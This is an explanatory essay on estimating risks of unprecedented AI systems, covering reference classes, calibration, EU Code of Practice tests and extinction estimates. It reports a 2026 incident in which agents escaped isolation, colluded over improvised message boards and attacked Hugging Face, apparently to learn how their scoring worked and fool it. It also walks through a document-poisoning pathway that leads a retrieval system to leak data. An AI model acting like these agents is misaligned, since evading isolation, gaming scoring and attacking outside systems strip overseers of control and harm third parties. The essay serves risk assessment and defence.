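# Estimating the risk of AI systems that have no precedent, and how much uncertainty to add

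## What a risk estimate rests on and what is lost without a precedent

A risk estimate gives the likelihood and severity of a particular harm. Insurers, aviation authorities and nuclear regulators have used such estimates for decades, starting where possible by counting what happened in earlier, similar cases. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence now need risk estimates too. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most advanced models should estimate and model those models' risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the code does not define those methods and that specialists have not agreed on them.

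The difficulty is worst for a first-of-a-kind system, because nobody has a record of how such systems behave. A system is first-of-a-kind if it differs from all earlier systems in a way that matters for the risk in question.

### Probability, severity, period and exposure

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) reduces a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a damage. Kaplan and Garrick object to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 million gives the same result as a certain loss of $10,000. An assessor should therefore report the probability and the damage separately.

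The probability means little unless the assessor also states the period and amount of exposure it covers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) includes examples from other industries. US aviation guidance limits the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. At that limit, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would have about a one in a hundred chance of such a failure each year. UK nuclear regulators measure risk per plant-year instead. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months might suit the business cycle, but note that a project to build a biological weapon could take several years and would then fall outside the estimate.

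The probability in a risk estimate usually comes from past cases, as it does in car insurance. *Collision coverage* (2025), a Highway Loss Data Institute fact sheet on American insurance losses, gives an average of 5.9 collision claims per 100 insured vehicle years for recent cars, pickups and SUVs, and an average cost of $10,267 per claim. A vehicle year is one vehicle insured for one year. An insurer who knows only that the next car is a recent passenger vehicle can put the chance of a claim in the coming year at roughly 6%, and the expected cost at 0.059 × $10,267, or about $600. The past cars are the reference class, the set of past cases whose outcomes the insurer uses to estimate the risk of the new case. The 6% is the base rate, the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred.

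The same data show why frequency and severity need separate columns. The smallest four-door cars produce claims about 49% more often than average, but those claims are cheap. Small sports cars produce claims about half as often as average, but at more than two and a half times the average cost, so they cost insurers more per year than the small four-doors do. Severity also varies from claim to claim. In a companion sheet on claims from 2024, the Highway Loss Data Institute found that about half came to less than $5,000, while the 5% at $25,000 or more accounted for 24% of the money paid.

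This works because insurers have data on many past cars that resemble the next one. They still have to decide which past cars count as similar (philosophers and forecasters call this the reference class problem), and the choice affects the estimate because claim frequency differs almost threefold between vehicle categories.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

The same percentage can describe a well-known risk or a poorly known one. Suppose an insurer knows from long records that 6 in 100 cars of a certain type lead to a claim each year. If it covers 10,000 of them, it expects 600 claims. Provided the accidents are independent, chance variation will leave the total between about 560 and 640 in nine years out of ten. Now suppose the insurer has no records for a new type of car and thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 2 in 100 or 10 in 100. Its probability of a claim on any one car is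 again 6%, but the year's total for 10,000 of these cars will be near 200 or near 1,000, and almost certainly not near 600.

The first case contains only chance variation, while the second adds uncertainty about the rate itself. Covering more cars averages out the chance variation, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the rate until claims start to come in. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for what repeated trials would show and "probability" for the assessor's state of knowledge. They recommend stating a prediction as a probability distribution over the possible frequencies, because 6% alone doesn't show which situation the assessor is in. They also insist that probability can be used for one-time events with no frequency data. The number then describes what the assessor knows, and another assessor with the same evidence should reach the same number.

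Assessors often express lack of knowledge as a range. A 90% range has, in the assessor's judgement, a 90% chance of containing the true value, usually with a 5% chance that the value is below the range and a 5% chance that it is above. How much to trust such ranges depends on the assessor's calibration, which is how well their stated confidence matches results. Over many questions, a calibrated assessor's 90% ranges contain the true value 90% of the time. A single range is not enough to judge whether an assessor is calibrated.

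People tend to give ranges that are too narrow when they estimate uncertain quantities. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) summarizes a large body of studies in which people gave 98% ranges. The true value should have fallen outside these ranges 2% of the time, but it typically did so more than 25% of the time. The ranges missed more often when people knew less about the quantity. When Kahneman and Tversky asked for the air distance between London and Tel Aviv, 15% of the ranges missed, compared with 28% for New Delhi and Peking, which are about the same distance apart. Respondents knew less about the second pair and did widen their ranges for it, but not enough.

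Weather forecasters were the exception. Their ranges for the next day's temperature missed about as often as they should have. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition and feedback, since a forecaster sees similar conditions many times and learns the outcome the next day. Estimating air distances is very different from estimating AI risk, so the 28% can't be assumed to apply to AI. But someone assessing a first-of-a-kind system does lack the repetition and feedback that weather forecasters had.

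### The outside view and the inside view

In the same report, Kahneman and Tversky distinguish base-rate data, which describe the outcomes of similar cases, from case data, which describe the details of the case at hand. A forecaster who starts from similar cases takes what is now called the outside view (Kahneman and Tversky called it the "external approach"), while one who reasons from the details takes the inside view.

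In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a forecast that his own team got badly wrong. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years, centred on two. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how comparable teams had fared. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had needed seven to ten years. He also rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took eight more years. Fox had already known how other teams had fared when he wrote down his own optimistic estimate, but he had not made the connection.

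Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside view a fluke, and one textbook is weak evidence. A better argument for the outside view is that a plan can fail in many ways. A building opens on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs, the weather holds, and so on. If twenty independent disturbances are possible, each with a 5% chance, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. People who go through a plan item by item find each disturbance unlikely and overlook the combined probability. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) add that decision makers strongly tend to regard their problems as unique, which gives them a reason to ignore past statistics even when good ones exist. This tendency is a reason for caution before calling an AI system unprecedented.

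Some problems are close to unique, though. In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky gave as examples the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of an effective cure for leukemia, and wrote that for such problems the expert has only case data to go on. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* treats human extinction caused by AI as an extreme case and concludes that it has no reference class. It concedes that this is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no forecast has a single correct reference class. The essay contrasts this with asteroid risk, which can be estimated. Astronomers have never observed an impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small ones, and physics lets them extrapolate from size to frequency. No comparable theory connects an AI system's abilities to the harm it will do.

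When a novel capability has no historical data behind it, assessors look for substitutes. For such cases, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities and ranges from specialists. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that elicitation may be necessary for rare and severe harms, but warns that its limits in this field remain underexplored. One limit, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that experts struggle to give informed judgements when they have no prior data to calibrate on. They can make up for missing data only to the extent that they have relevant knowledge from elsewhere.

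AI's contribution to attacks is hard to measure from existing incident records. Jackson and colleagues note that databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played any part. And as attackers start to use AI in their ordinary operations, it becomes harder to obtain data on attacks without AI, which are needed as a baseline.

### Widening and shifting

An assessor who distrusts an estimate can widen the range around it without moving the central value, or shift the central value because past estimates erred in one direction. The textbook project shows why it is a mistake to call both "adding more uncertainty", as people often do. The team's answers can be treated as a range of 1.5 to 2.5 years around a centre of 2.

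| Correction | Centre (years) | Range (years) | Contains the actual 8 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 | No |
| Widening to double the width | 2 | 1 to 3 | No |
| Shifting to the middle of the other teams' times | 8.5 | 8 to 9 | Just |
| Shifting and widening | 8.5 | 7 to 10 | Yes |

To reach eight years only by widening its range symmetrically, the team would have needed a range from minus four to eight years, which is absurd. The more cautious members probably added a few months as a margin of error, Kahneman writes, but their estimate needed to increase by years.

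Kahneman and Tversky give a separate formula for each correction. Their formula for the shift can be illustrated with a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The publisher correctly picks the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which converts into a predictability score of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. The correction lowers the forecast because high forecasts based on weak evidence tend to be too high.

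The assessor calculates the width of the estimate by multiplying the range of outcomes in the reference class by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and results. If ρ is 0.4, the factor is 0.92, so what the publisher knows about this particular book makes the range only 8% narrower than the range for books of its type. An expert who gives a far narrower range than that is probably overconfident.

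Kahneman and Tversky suggested these procedures but had not tested them systematically. The more serious problem for a first-of-a-kind system is that both formulas require the average and spread of a reference class. Ignorance alone is a reason to widen the range around an estimate, though it does not determine by how much. It is not a reason to shift the estimate, because that requires evidence about whether earlier estimates were too high or too low.

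### Why AI developers test for capabilities

AI companies have mostly measured what their models can do instead of estimating the risk directly. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. Developers test whether models reach such thresholds, for instance by measuring how much a model can help with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon.

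Koessler and colleagues explain that when there is little data from past incidents, an estimate of harm has to come from modelling and expert judgement, which are both less reliable than a record of incidents. They add that a developer can test a model's abilities before release, and that the results are much less uncertain than any estimate of the harm those abilities could cause.

The drawback is that a capability is only a source of risk. Kaplan and Garrick make the same distinction with the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone but a much greater risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat than to a passenger on the Queen Elizabeth. How much harm an AI capability leads to depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are, and how well their targets defend themselves. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) criticizes the companies' frameworks for limiting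 what models can do but not the risk itself. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds in practice. That order makes sense, but it requires the missing risk estimate from the start.

An assessor who must estimate risk without a precedent can choose among three approaches. Reference-class forecasting bases the estimate on the recorded outcomes of past cases that resemble the new one in some respect. Expert elicitation adjusted for novelty collects probabilities and ranges from specialists, then corrects them for how unfamiliar the system is. The safety-margin approach sets a capability threshold and requires stronger safeguards while a model's test results are still some distance below the dangerous level.

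## Working out what is new and what past evidence still applies

Whichever approach an assessor chooses, they first need to list how the new system differs from earlier ones and judge whether each difference could change the risk. Few systems are new in every respect, and the list shows where old evidence still applies and where the assessor has to look for something else.

Assessors can start from existing checklists. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the EU Code of Practice that covers severe risks from the most advanced models. It lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies to behave in a certain way) and 13 other sources of risk, such as access to tools, the number of users and the level of human oversight. Developers who sign the Code also commit to describing how a model differs from others they have put on the market.

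Suppose a company sells a coding assistant that suggests code to programmers, and plans to replace it with an agent that writes and runs code by itself. An assessor wants to estimate the risk that criminals will use the agent to break into companies' computers. The inventory might look like this:

| Difference | Could it change the risk of break-ins? | Past evidence that still applies |
|---|---|---|
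| Capability: finds more software flaws in tests | Yes, more attempts could succeed | Success rates of attacks without AI, as a starting point |
| Autonomy: works for two days without instructions | Yes, one criminal could run many attacks at once | Little, since earlier attackers had to direct each attack |
| Tools: runs commands and browses the web | Yes, it can carry out steps that the old assistant only described | Records of how human attackers use the same commands |
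| Scale of use: 2 million users instead of 50,000 | Yes, more criminals will have access | The rate of misuse per user, if the new users resemble the old ones |
| Safeguards: the same filters as before | Possibly, if long tasks get past filters designed for single requests | Earlier attempts to get around the filters |
| Users: anyone can sign up, not only companies | Yes, criminals no longer need a company account | Misuse of other products with open sign-up |

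The answers depend on the type of harm. For example, if the agent also writes better Norwegian than the old assistant did, that matters for email fraud but hardly affects break-ins through software flaws.

The assessor also has to carry over the rate of past misuse rather than the number of cases. If the company found 10 cases a year among its 50,000 old users, the same rate would mean 400 a year among 2 million. Open sign-up may also attract users who are more likely to misuse the system, in which case the old rate would be too low.

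Assessing the differences one at a time can miss their combined effects. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends first asking, for each feature of a system, what would become possible if it alone reached its highest plausible level, and then looking at pairs of features. The six differences in the table make 15 pairs, which is manageable. Combinations of three or more can matter too. In the paper's example, advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system could together allow attacks that no two of them would. But the number of combinations grows quickly, so for these larger combinations the paper suggests working from known and imagined threats instead of trying to cover them all.

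### Splitting a harm into familiar and new steps

A new system may differ from earlier ones in a way that matters for the risk, but the difference may affect only some of the steps that lead to harm. Nuclear and aerospace engineers use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they split an accident into a chain of events and estimate the probability of each. They can then estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened, as long as they have evidence about the events in the chain.

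Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the method to AI. They trace "risk pathways" from a feature of the system to a harm in the world, and each pathway has six elements. One of their examples is an attack on an AI system that looks up information in a collection of documents:

1. **Source:** the system can add outside documents to its collection.
2. **Hazard near the source:** an attacker can submit a document that contains hidden instructions.
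3. **Intermediate steps:** the system processes the document and stores it.
4. **Propagation:** the system later retrieves the document while answering an ordinary question, and follows the instructions.
5. **Hazard near the harm:** the system sends sensitive data to an outsider.
6. **Area of harm:** people's privacy and security.

An assessor can work forward from the source to what it might lead to, or backward from the harm to what it would require. Working backward is especially useful for a first-of-a-kind system, because other sources have often caused the same kind of harm before. For example, companies have leaked confidential data for decades, so the consequences of the last two steps are fairly well known, whatever caused the leak.

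Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, broke down nine types of cyberattack in a similar way. Each of their models has four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. They first set values for attacks with little or no AI, using data on known attackers, case studies and expert review. They then estimated how much AI changes each factor. No records of these changes exist, so they took the values from experts and from language models playing the role of experts.

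*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a formula for the harm that AI adds to one type of attack. If N is the number of attempts, P the probability of success and h the damage per success, then

added harm = (N × P × h with AI) − (N × P × h without AI).

Suppose that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year without AI, that 5% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is 1,000 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $10 million a year. The assessor thinks that AI could at most double the number of attempts and at most double the success rate, that it won't reduce either, and that the damage per success will stay the same. The expected damage with AI is then between $10 million and $40 million a year, so AI adds at most $30 million. If the assessor had instead called AI-assisted attacks unprecedented and ignored the past figures for attempts, success rate and damage, they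 would have no good reason to prefer an estimate of $30 million to one of $3 billion.

The calculation assumes that the familiar numbers do not change. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also holds the damage per successful attack fixed in its main calculation. But Murray and colleagues point out that AI may let criminals attack larger and better defended victims, and in their models all four factors contribute to the increase in risk. If damage per attack also doubled in the example, the upper end of the total would rise to $80 million. Old damage figures apply only while attackers keep choosing the same kinds of victims, and the assessor should write that assumption next to the number.

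Splitting a risk into steps helps more when fewer of the steps are new. If an assessor knows each of three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, their product could vary by a factor of 1,000. If good records exist for two of the three, the product could vary by only a factor of ten. For a system that is new at every step, splitting mainly helps people find out where they disagree.

A baseline without AI also makes the estimate easier to check. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold increase in damage. If yearly losses then show no effect, the assessors should review the model.

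### The EU test for a "similarly safe or safer model"

Developers often want to treat a new model as a small update so that they can rely on the assessment of an older one. US launch regulators face a similar question when they decide whether two rockets are alike enough to share a flight record. The Code contains a formal test for whether a new model is similar enough to an older one. If a model passes for a particular risk, the developer can skip the outside evaluations that the Code otherwise requires for that risk, and doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release. Siméon Campos of the non-profit SaferAI, in his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, called the clause "pretty broad ranging".

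The developer first needs an older model to compare with, which the Code calls a safe reference model. The older model must meet three requirements:

- It was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The developer has enough insight into its architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances (what its tools and surroundings allow it to do) and safeguards. The Code takes this for granted when the developer built the model itself.
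- No other reasonable grounds exist to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions:

- **Scenarios.** After looking for risks, the developer does not reasonably foresee any way for the harm to come about that is materially different from those for the reference model.
- **Benchmarks.** The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard a minor increase in capability if it does not materially increase the risk.
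- **Other differences.** The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

Measurements contain errors, and a developer may lack information about the reference model. The Code therefore requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" when the developer judges the benchmarks, the other differences and its insight into the reference model. This margin is separate from the one in Measure 4.1, which applies when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable.

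The Code does not specify how wide a margin is sufficient, but statistics can give a minimum for the benchmarks. Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 2 points. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83 points. For the developer to be 95% confident that the new model is no better than the old one, the new model would need to score about 1.645 × 2.83, or 4.7 points, lower. This margin covers only random measurement error, not the possibility that the tests measure the wrong thing.

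If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another that qualifies or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

A model can pass on benchmarks and still fail the test. In a hypothetical example, a developer releases a smaller, cheaper version of its main model. The reference model scores 70 on general ability and 52 on cybersecurity, while the small one scores 64 and 46, comfortably lower on both. But the small model is cheap enough for customers to run hundreds of copies at once, and the developer has added a shared workspace where the copies leave notes for each other. Hundreds of copies could now search a company's network for weaknesses in parallel and pool what they find. The reference model was expensive and worked alone, so this is a materially different scenario, and the small model fails the first condition. The benchmarks couldn't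 have shown the problem because they tested one copy at a time.

Here the developer has to rely mostly on the condition on scenarios, because the third condition names capabilities, propensities and safeguards but not affordances. A shared workspace would count only under "other reasonable grounds". But the scenario condition depends on what the developer foresees, and it is the only one of the three to which the Code attaches no margin. A developer who never thinks of copies working together will pass the small model on all three conditions and then credit it with a safety record that came from a system working alone. That record may also be thin, since a reference model can qualify if it was on the market before July 2025 and nothing suggests that its risks are unacceptable.

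### Failure routes that nobody listed

Something close to that hypothetical happened in July 2026. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests with tens of thousands of AI agents, which it had intended to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines what happened next. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had impossible tasks, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scoring worked in order to fool it.

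Published checklists already covered this kind of behaviour in general terms. The EU's list of propensities includes "colluding" with other AI systems, and Wisakanto and colleagues mention failures that arise only when several agents interact. But an assessor who trusted the isolation would have had good reason to dismiss those items. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several risks that its network controls were intended to address, including uncontrolled outbound traffic and poor visibility into what a model does on the network, but it does not list communication between agents.

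According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the behaviour probably grew out of training that let agents work together through a dedicated tool. Some agents then learned to collaborate without it. An inventory would probably have listed teamwork as a new capability, but only where the developer had enabled it. OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, agents that persisted for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own tasks. Each of these looks fairly harmless alone, so assessors need to consider them in combination.

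OpenAI had evidence before the attack that its assumption was wrong. One of its teams saw agents using an improvised message board in late May. In late June, staff responding to a security alert connected unusual network activity to the same kind of message board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board or understand its significance. An inventory should therefore state why the assessor ruled out each route and what observation would put it back on the list. For this route, the reason would have been that the agents were isolated, and a single message between two agents should have been enough to put it back.

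Even people who knew the attack had happened did not guess how. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, or several started by a single one. She had also assumed that they were trying to get the answers to their tasks. If a specialist can be this wrong after the event, a list specialists make beforehand will have gaps. The Code requires developers to include open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behaviour instead of checking for known problems. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer in the estimate for risks nobody has thought of, but this doesn't settle how large it should be.

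The incident also shows how much an estimate depends on the safeguards line of the inventory. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later tested how often a model compromises infrastructure in this kind of evaluation, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT. So a lack of such incidents among ChatGPT users would have been poor evidence about how the same model would behave in an internal test.

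Much of the attack was familiar. The agents used login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, exploited unknown software flaws and moved from one system to the next, as human intruders do. OpenAI concludes that basic security measures remain as important as ever, but that organisations should stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, or that the attention and coordination of human attackers limit its pace. Treating the whole incident as unprecedented would discard the long record of human intrusions, which still describes most of the steps. Classing it as cheating on tests would also mislead, because past cases mostly involved single agents that edited a test or looked up an answer. A forecast based on those cases would not have anticipated anything like 700 agents attacking another company.

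## Choosing reference classes and seeing how far the answer depends on them

An assessor could have classed the Hugging Face attack with human intrusions or with cheating on tests, and each class would have led to a different forecast. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this reference class problem in 1949. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) adapt a 2007 definition by the philosopher Alan Hájek. Under their definition, the problem arises when a case belongs to two classes with different base rates and neither class lies entirely inside the other. An assessor can learn both base rates from the data, but not which one applies to the case.

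One of their examples is a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 10 of whom paid. Ten spectators are former boy scouts, 9 of whom paid, and three are Canadians, 2 of whom paid. Alfred is the only spectator who is both. The chance that he didn't pay is 99% if he counts as a spectator, 10% if he counts as a scout and 33% if he counts as a Canadian. Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable data. His rule excludes the class of all spectators, but it doesn't decide between scouts and Canadians, and the class of Canadian scouts contains only Alfred.

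In this version, the totals happen to show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people unless Alfred is counted in both groups, and only ten people paid. If the total had been eleven, the puzzle would remain unsolved. Assessors should check how their reference classes overlap before choosing between them.

Sometimes one reference class is plainly better than another. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where most attendants were black and few members were. A white woman mistook the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member, for an attendant and told him to bring her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms, so she could have made a much better guess by classing people by clothes rather than race.

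The problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions of the same kind. Suppose one hospital model gives each of 1,000 patients a 10% chance of readmission, and another gives each of them 30%. If 280 are readmitted, the first model was wrong about this group, and its developers can correct it. Roth and Tolbert show that two models which often disagree can't both keep passing such checks. The assessor of a first-of-a-kind system has only one case, so they can't run this check on the system as a whole. But they can check predictions about any step that recurs often, such as what share of users will attempt misuse.

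### Narrow and wide classes

The cases in a narrow reference class resemble the new case more closely, but there are fewer of them. If an assessor accepts only identical cases, the class is empty.

Suppose a company wants to release an agent that runs commands on customers' computers, but will delay it if the chance of a serious security failure in the first year is above 7%. Of 1,000 earlier software products, 50 (5%) had such a failure. Only 20 of those products could run commands, and 2 (10%) of them had a failure. The company would release the agent if it estimated the risk from all 1,000 products, but delay it if it used only the 20 that could run commands.

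The 90% range for the failure rate is about 4% to 6% in the wide class and about 2% to 28% in the narrow one. The wide class gives a tighter range, but that range covers only chance variation among the 1,000 products, not the possibility that the agent is unlike most of them. That possibility is the more important uncertainty, and an assessor who reports only "4% to 6%" leaves it out. The narrow class fits the agent better, but with 2 failures among 20 products, the true rate could be well below the limit or several times above it.

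### Five classes for AI-caused extinction

Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), applied reference classes to an outcome with no precedent at all, human extinction caused by superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI). He looked for sets of past events to which the arrival of such an AI could belong, and calculated how often they ended in something comparable to extinction. These are his figures for a period of fifty years:

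| Reference class | What he counts | Lowest to highest estimate | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Other species that die out after one appears | 0 to 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known extinction threats | Estimated chance of extinction from asteroids, biological attacks and so on | 0 to 0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |
| Earlier inventions | Inventions that might have seemed able to cause extinction | 0.61% to 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
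| AI incidents | Deaths linked to AI so far, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0 to 0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Product defects | Recalls and safety problems of cars, drugs and meat | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |

The case for using species as a reference class is that people already compare humans facing superhuman AI with animals facing humans. Many arguments about AI risk are about intelligence in general, so they should apply to intelligent animals too. The main reason for doubt is that humans wiped out other species through means such as hunting and disease, which may have little to do with how an AI would cause harm. The method also treats humanity as a randomly chosen species, although few large animal species have been as numerous or widespread.

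Known extinction threats are a natural reference class for anyone who sees AI as one more proposed cause of human extinction, or who thinks killing everyone is very hard whatever the cause. But unlike an asteroid, an AI might pursue goals, which could make it much more dangerous. Natural risks may also have been larger than they appear, because people can only look back on a history they survived.

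AI clearly belongs in the reference class of inventions. But no invention has caused human extinction, so the estimate depends on the formula used for classes with no events and on how many inventions the assessor counts. Freitas-Groff gets 5.0% when he groups threatening inventions into categories and 0.6% when he counts them one by one, using the same history both times.

He finds AI incidents uninformative about extinction because so few have killed anyone. He fitted several standard statistical curves to extrapolate from a handful of deaths to 8 billion. Some gave a probability of zero and the highest gave about 1 in 10,000 a year, but none fitted the data well enough to pass a statistical test. The table's maximum of 0.104% appears to be the ten-year figure. Over fifty years, his highest annual estimate would give 0.52%. Product defects have better data, but the estimate depends on which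 defects count as a catastrophe. Manufacturers recalled 58.5% of car models within fifty years of production, while safety problems led to the withdrawal of 1.35% of drugs.

Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the others. He also gives less weight to estimates that largely repeat each other. His estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines and interprets the classes. He calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise and offers the numbers as a starting point that readers should adjust.

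Even within a reference class, the estimate depends on which members are counted. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived, which gives 50% if humans are the only relevant newly capable species. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows the other seven have caused no extinctions, so the average for a great ape is 50% / 8, or 6.25%. If all 450 or so species of primate count, the average is 0.11%. Nobody disputes the number of extinctions, but the estimate changes 450-fold depending on which animals are considered clever enough to include.

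He also had to decide how fast an AI would act. If it caused extinctions only as quickly as humans did, the measures based on humans would give zero for the first fifty years. If its pace depended on how much computation it performed, he would expect the full effect within those fifty years.

A second set of reference classes concerns how much of humanity's resources an AI might control. It includes governments and companies, which are in some sense more intelligent than the individuals in them. These classes give a result between 5% and 60%, much higher than the result for extinction, so an assessor who considers only extinction could miss most of what these comparisons suggest.

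An obvious objection is that this becomes "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it and the disagreement remains. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of estimates still indicates a reasonable range, and that the exercise shows which class someone must rely on to get a high or low number. The last point is the most useful. In his data, for example, people who rely more on what humans did to other animals should worry more about AI.

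### Averaging across classes

For newly capable species, the arithmetic mean is almost 13 times the geometric mean. The study's detailed section gives slightly different figures (8.24% and 0.907%), which put the ratio at about nine. Across all the classes, the fifty-year average is 3.75% using the arithmetic mean and 0.032% using the geometric mean.

An arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by their number, so the highest estimates largely determine the result. A geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, so very low estimates affect the result much more. If two reference classes give 10% and 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is √(0.1 × 0.00001), or 0.1%. Freitas-Groff applies the geometric mean to odds, p / (1 − p), but for small probabilities the result is nearly the same.

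A single zero makes the whole geometric mean zero, so he replaces each zero with the smallest nonzero estimate. The arithmetic mean still includes the zeros. This is why the table shows a higher geometric mean than arithmetic mean for AI incidents, which normally can't happen.

The right averaging rule depends on what the classes represent. If exactly one class is the correct comparison and the assessor thinks each is equally likely to be it, the arithmetic mean follows from the rules of probability. For example, a 50% chance that the answer is 10% and a 50% chance that it is 0.001% make about 5%. A geometric mean makes more sense if every class gives a rough estimate of the same quantity, and each estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The classes for a first-of-a-kind system are usually competing views of what the system resembles, so the arithmetic mean is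 easier to justify. However, one badly chosen class with a high base rate can determine the result. Assessors face the same choice between means when they pool experts' answers.

### Are such probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use any of these numbers to set public policy, such as restrictions on releasing AI models openly. They do not object to forecasting extinction as an academic activity, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision makers.

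The essay starts from the principle that governments should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability therefore has to be able to explain it. One reader objected in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, or that restrictions would increase the risk, which the essay also claims. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, adds that calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vaguer one than a probability. The principle is still a good reason to demand explanations, but it applies equally to low estimates that governments use to justify doing nothing.

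Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability: past cases, a theory or a forecaster's judgement. They reject past cases because animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents provide no evidence on the central questions of whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. Hickman answers that other serious risks also lack a clear reference class. For example, nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, but it is still worth asking what would make their use more likely.

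She also points to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the community put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, less than two weeks before the invasion. This is a weak answer to the essay because invasions have many precedents and forecasters could watch an army gather at the border.

The essay objects that existing theoretical models of AI progress rest on tenuous assumptions, such as that human-level AI would need about as many computations as a human brain. Even if that were true, it wouldn't show whether people could control the AI. This objection seems right for extinction, but it is weaker for narrower harms, such as the break-ins in the previous section, because records exist for some of the steps.

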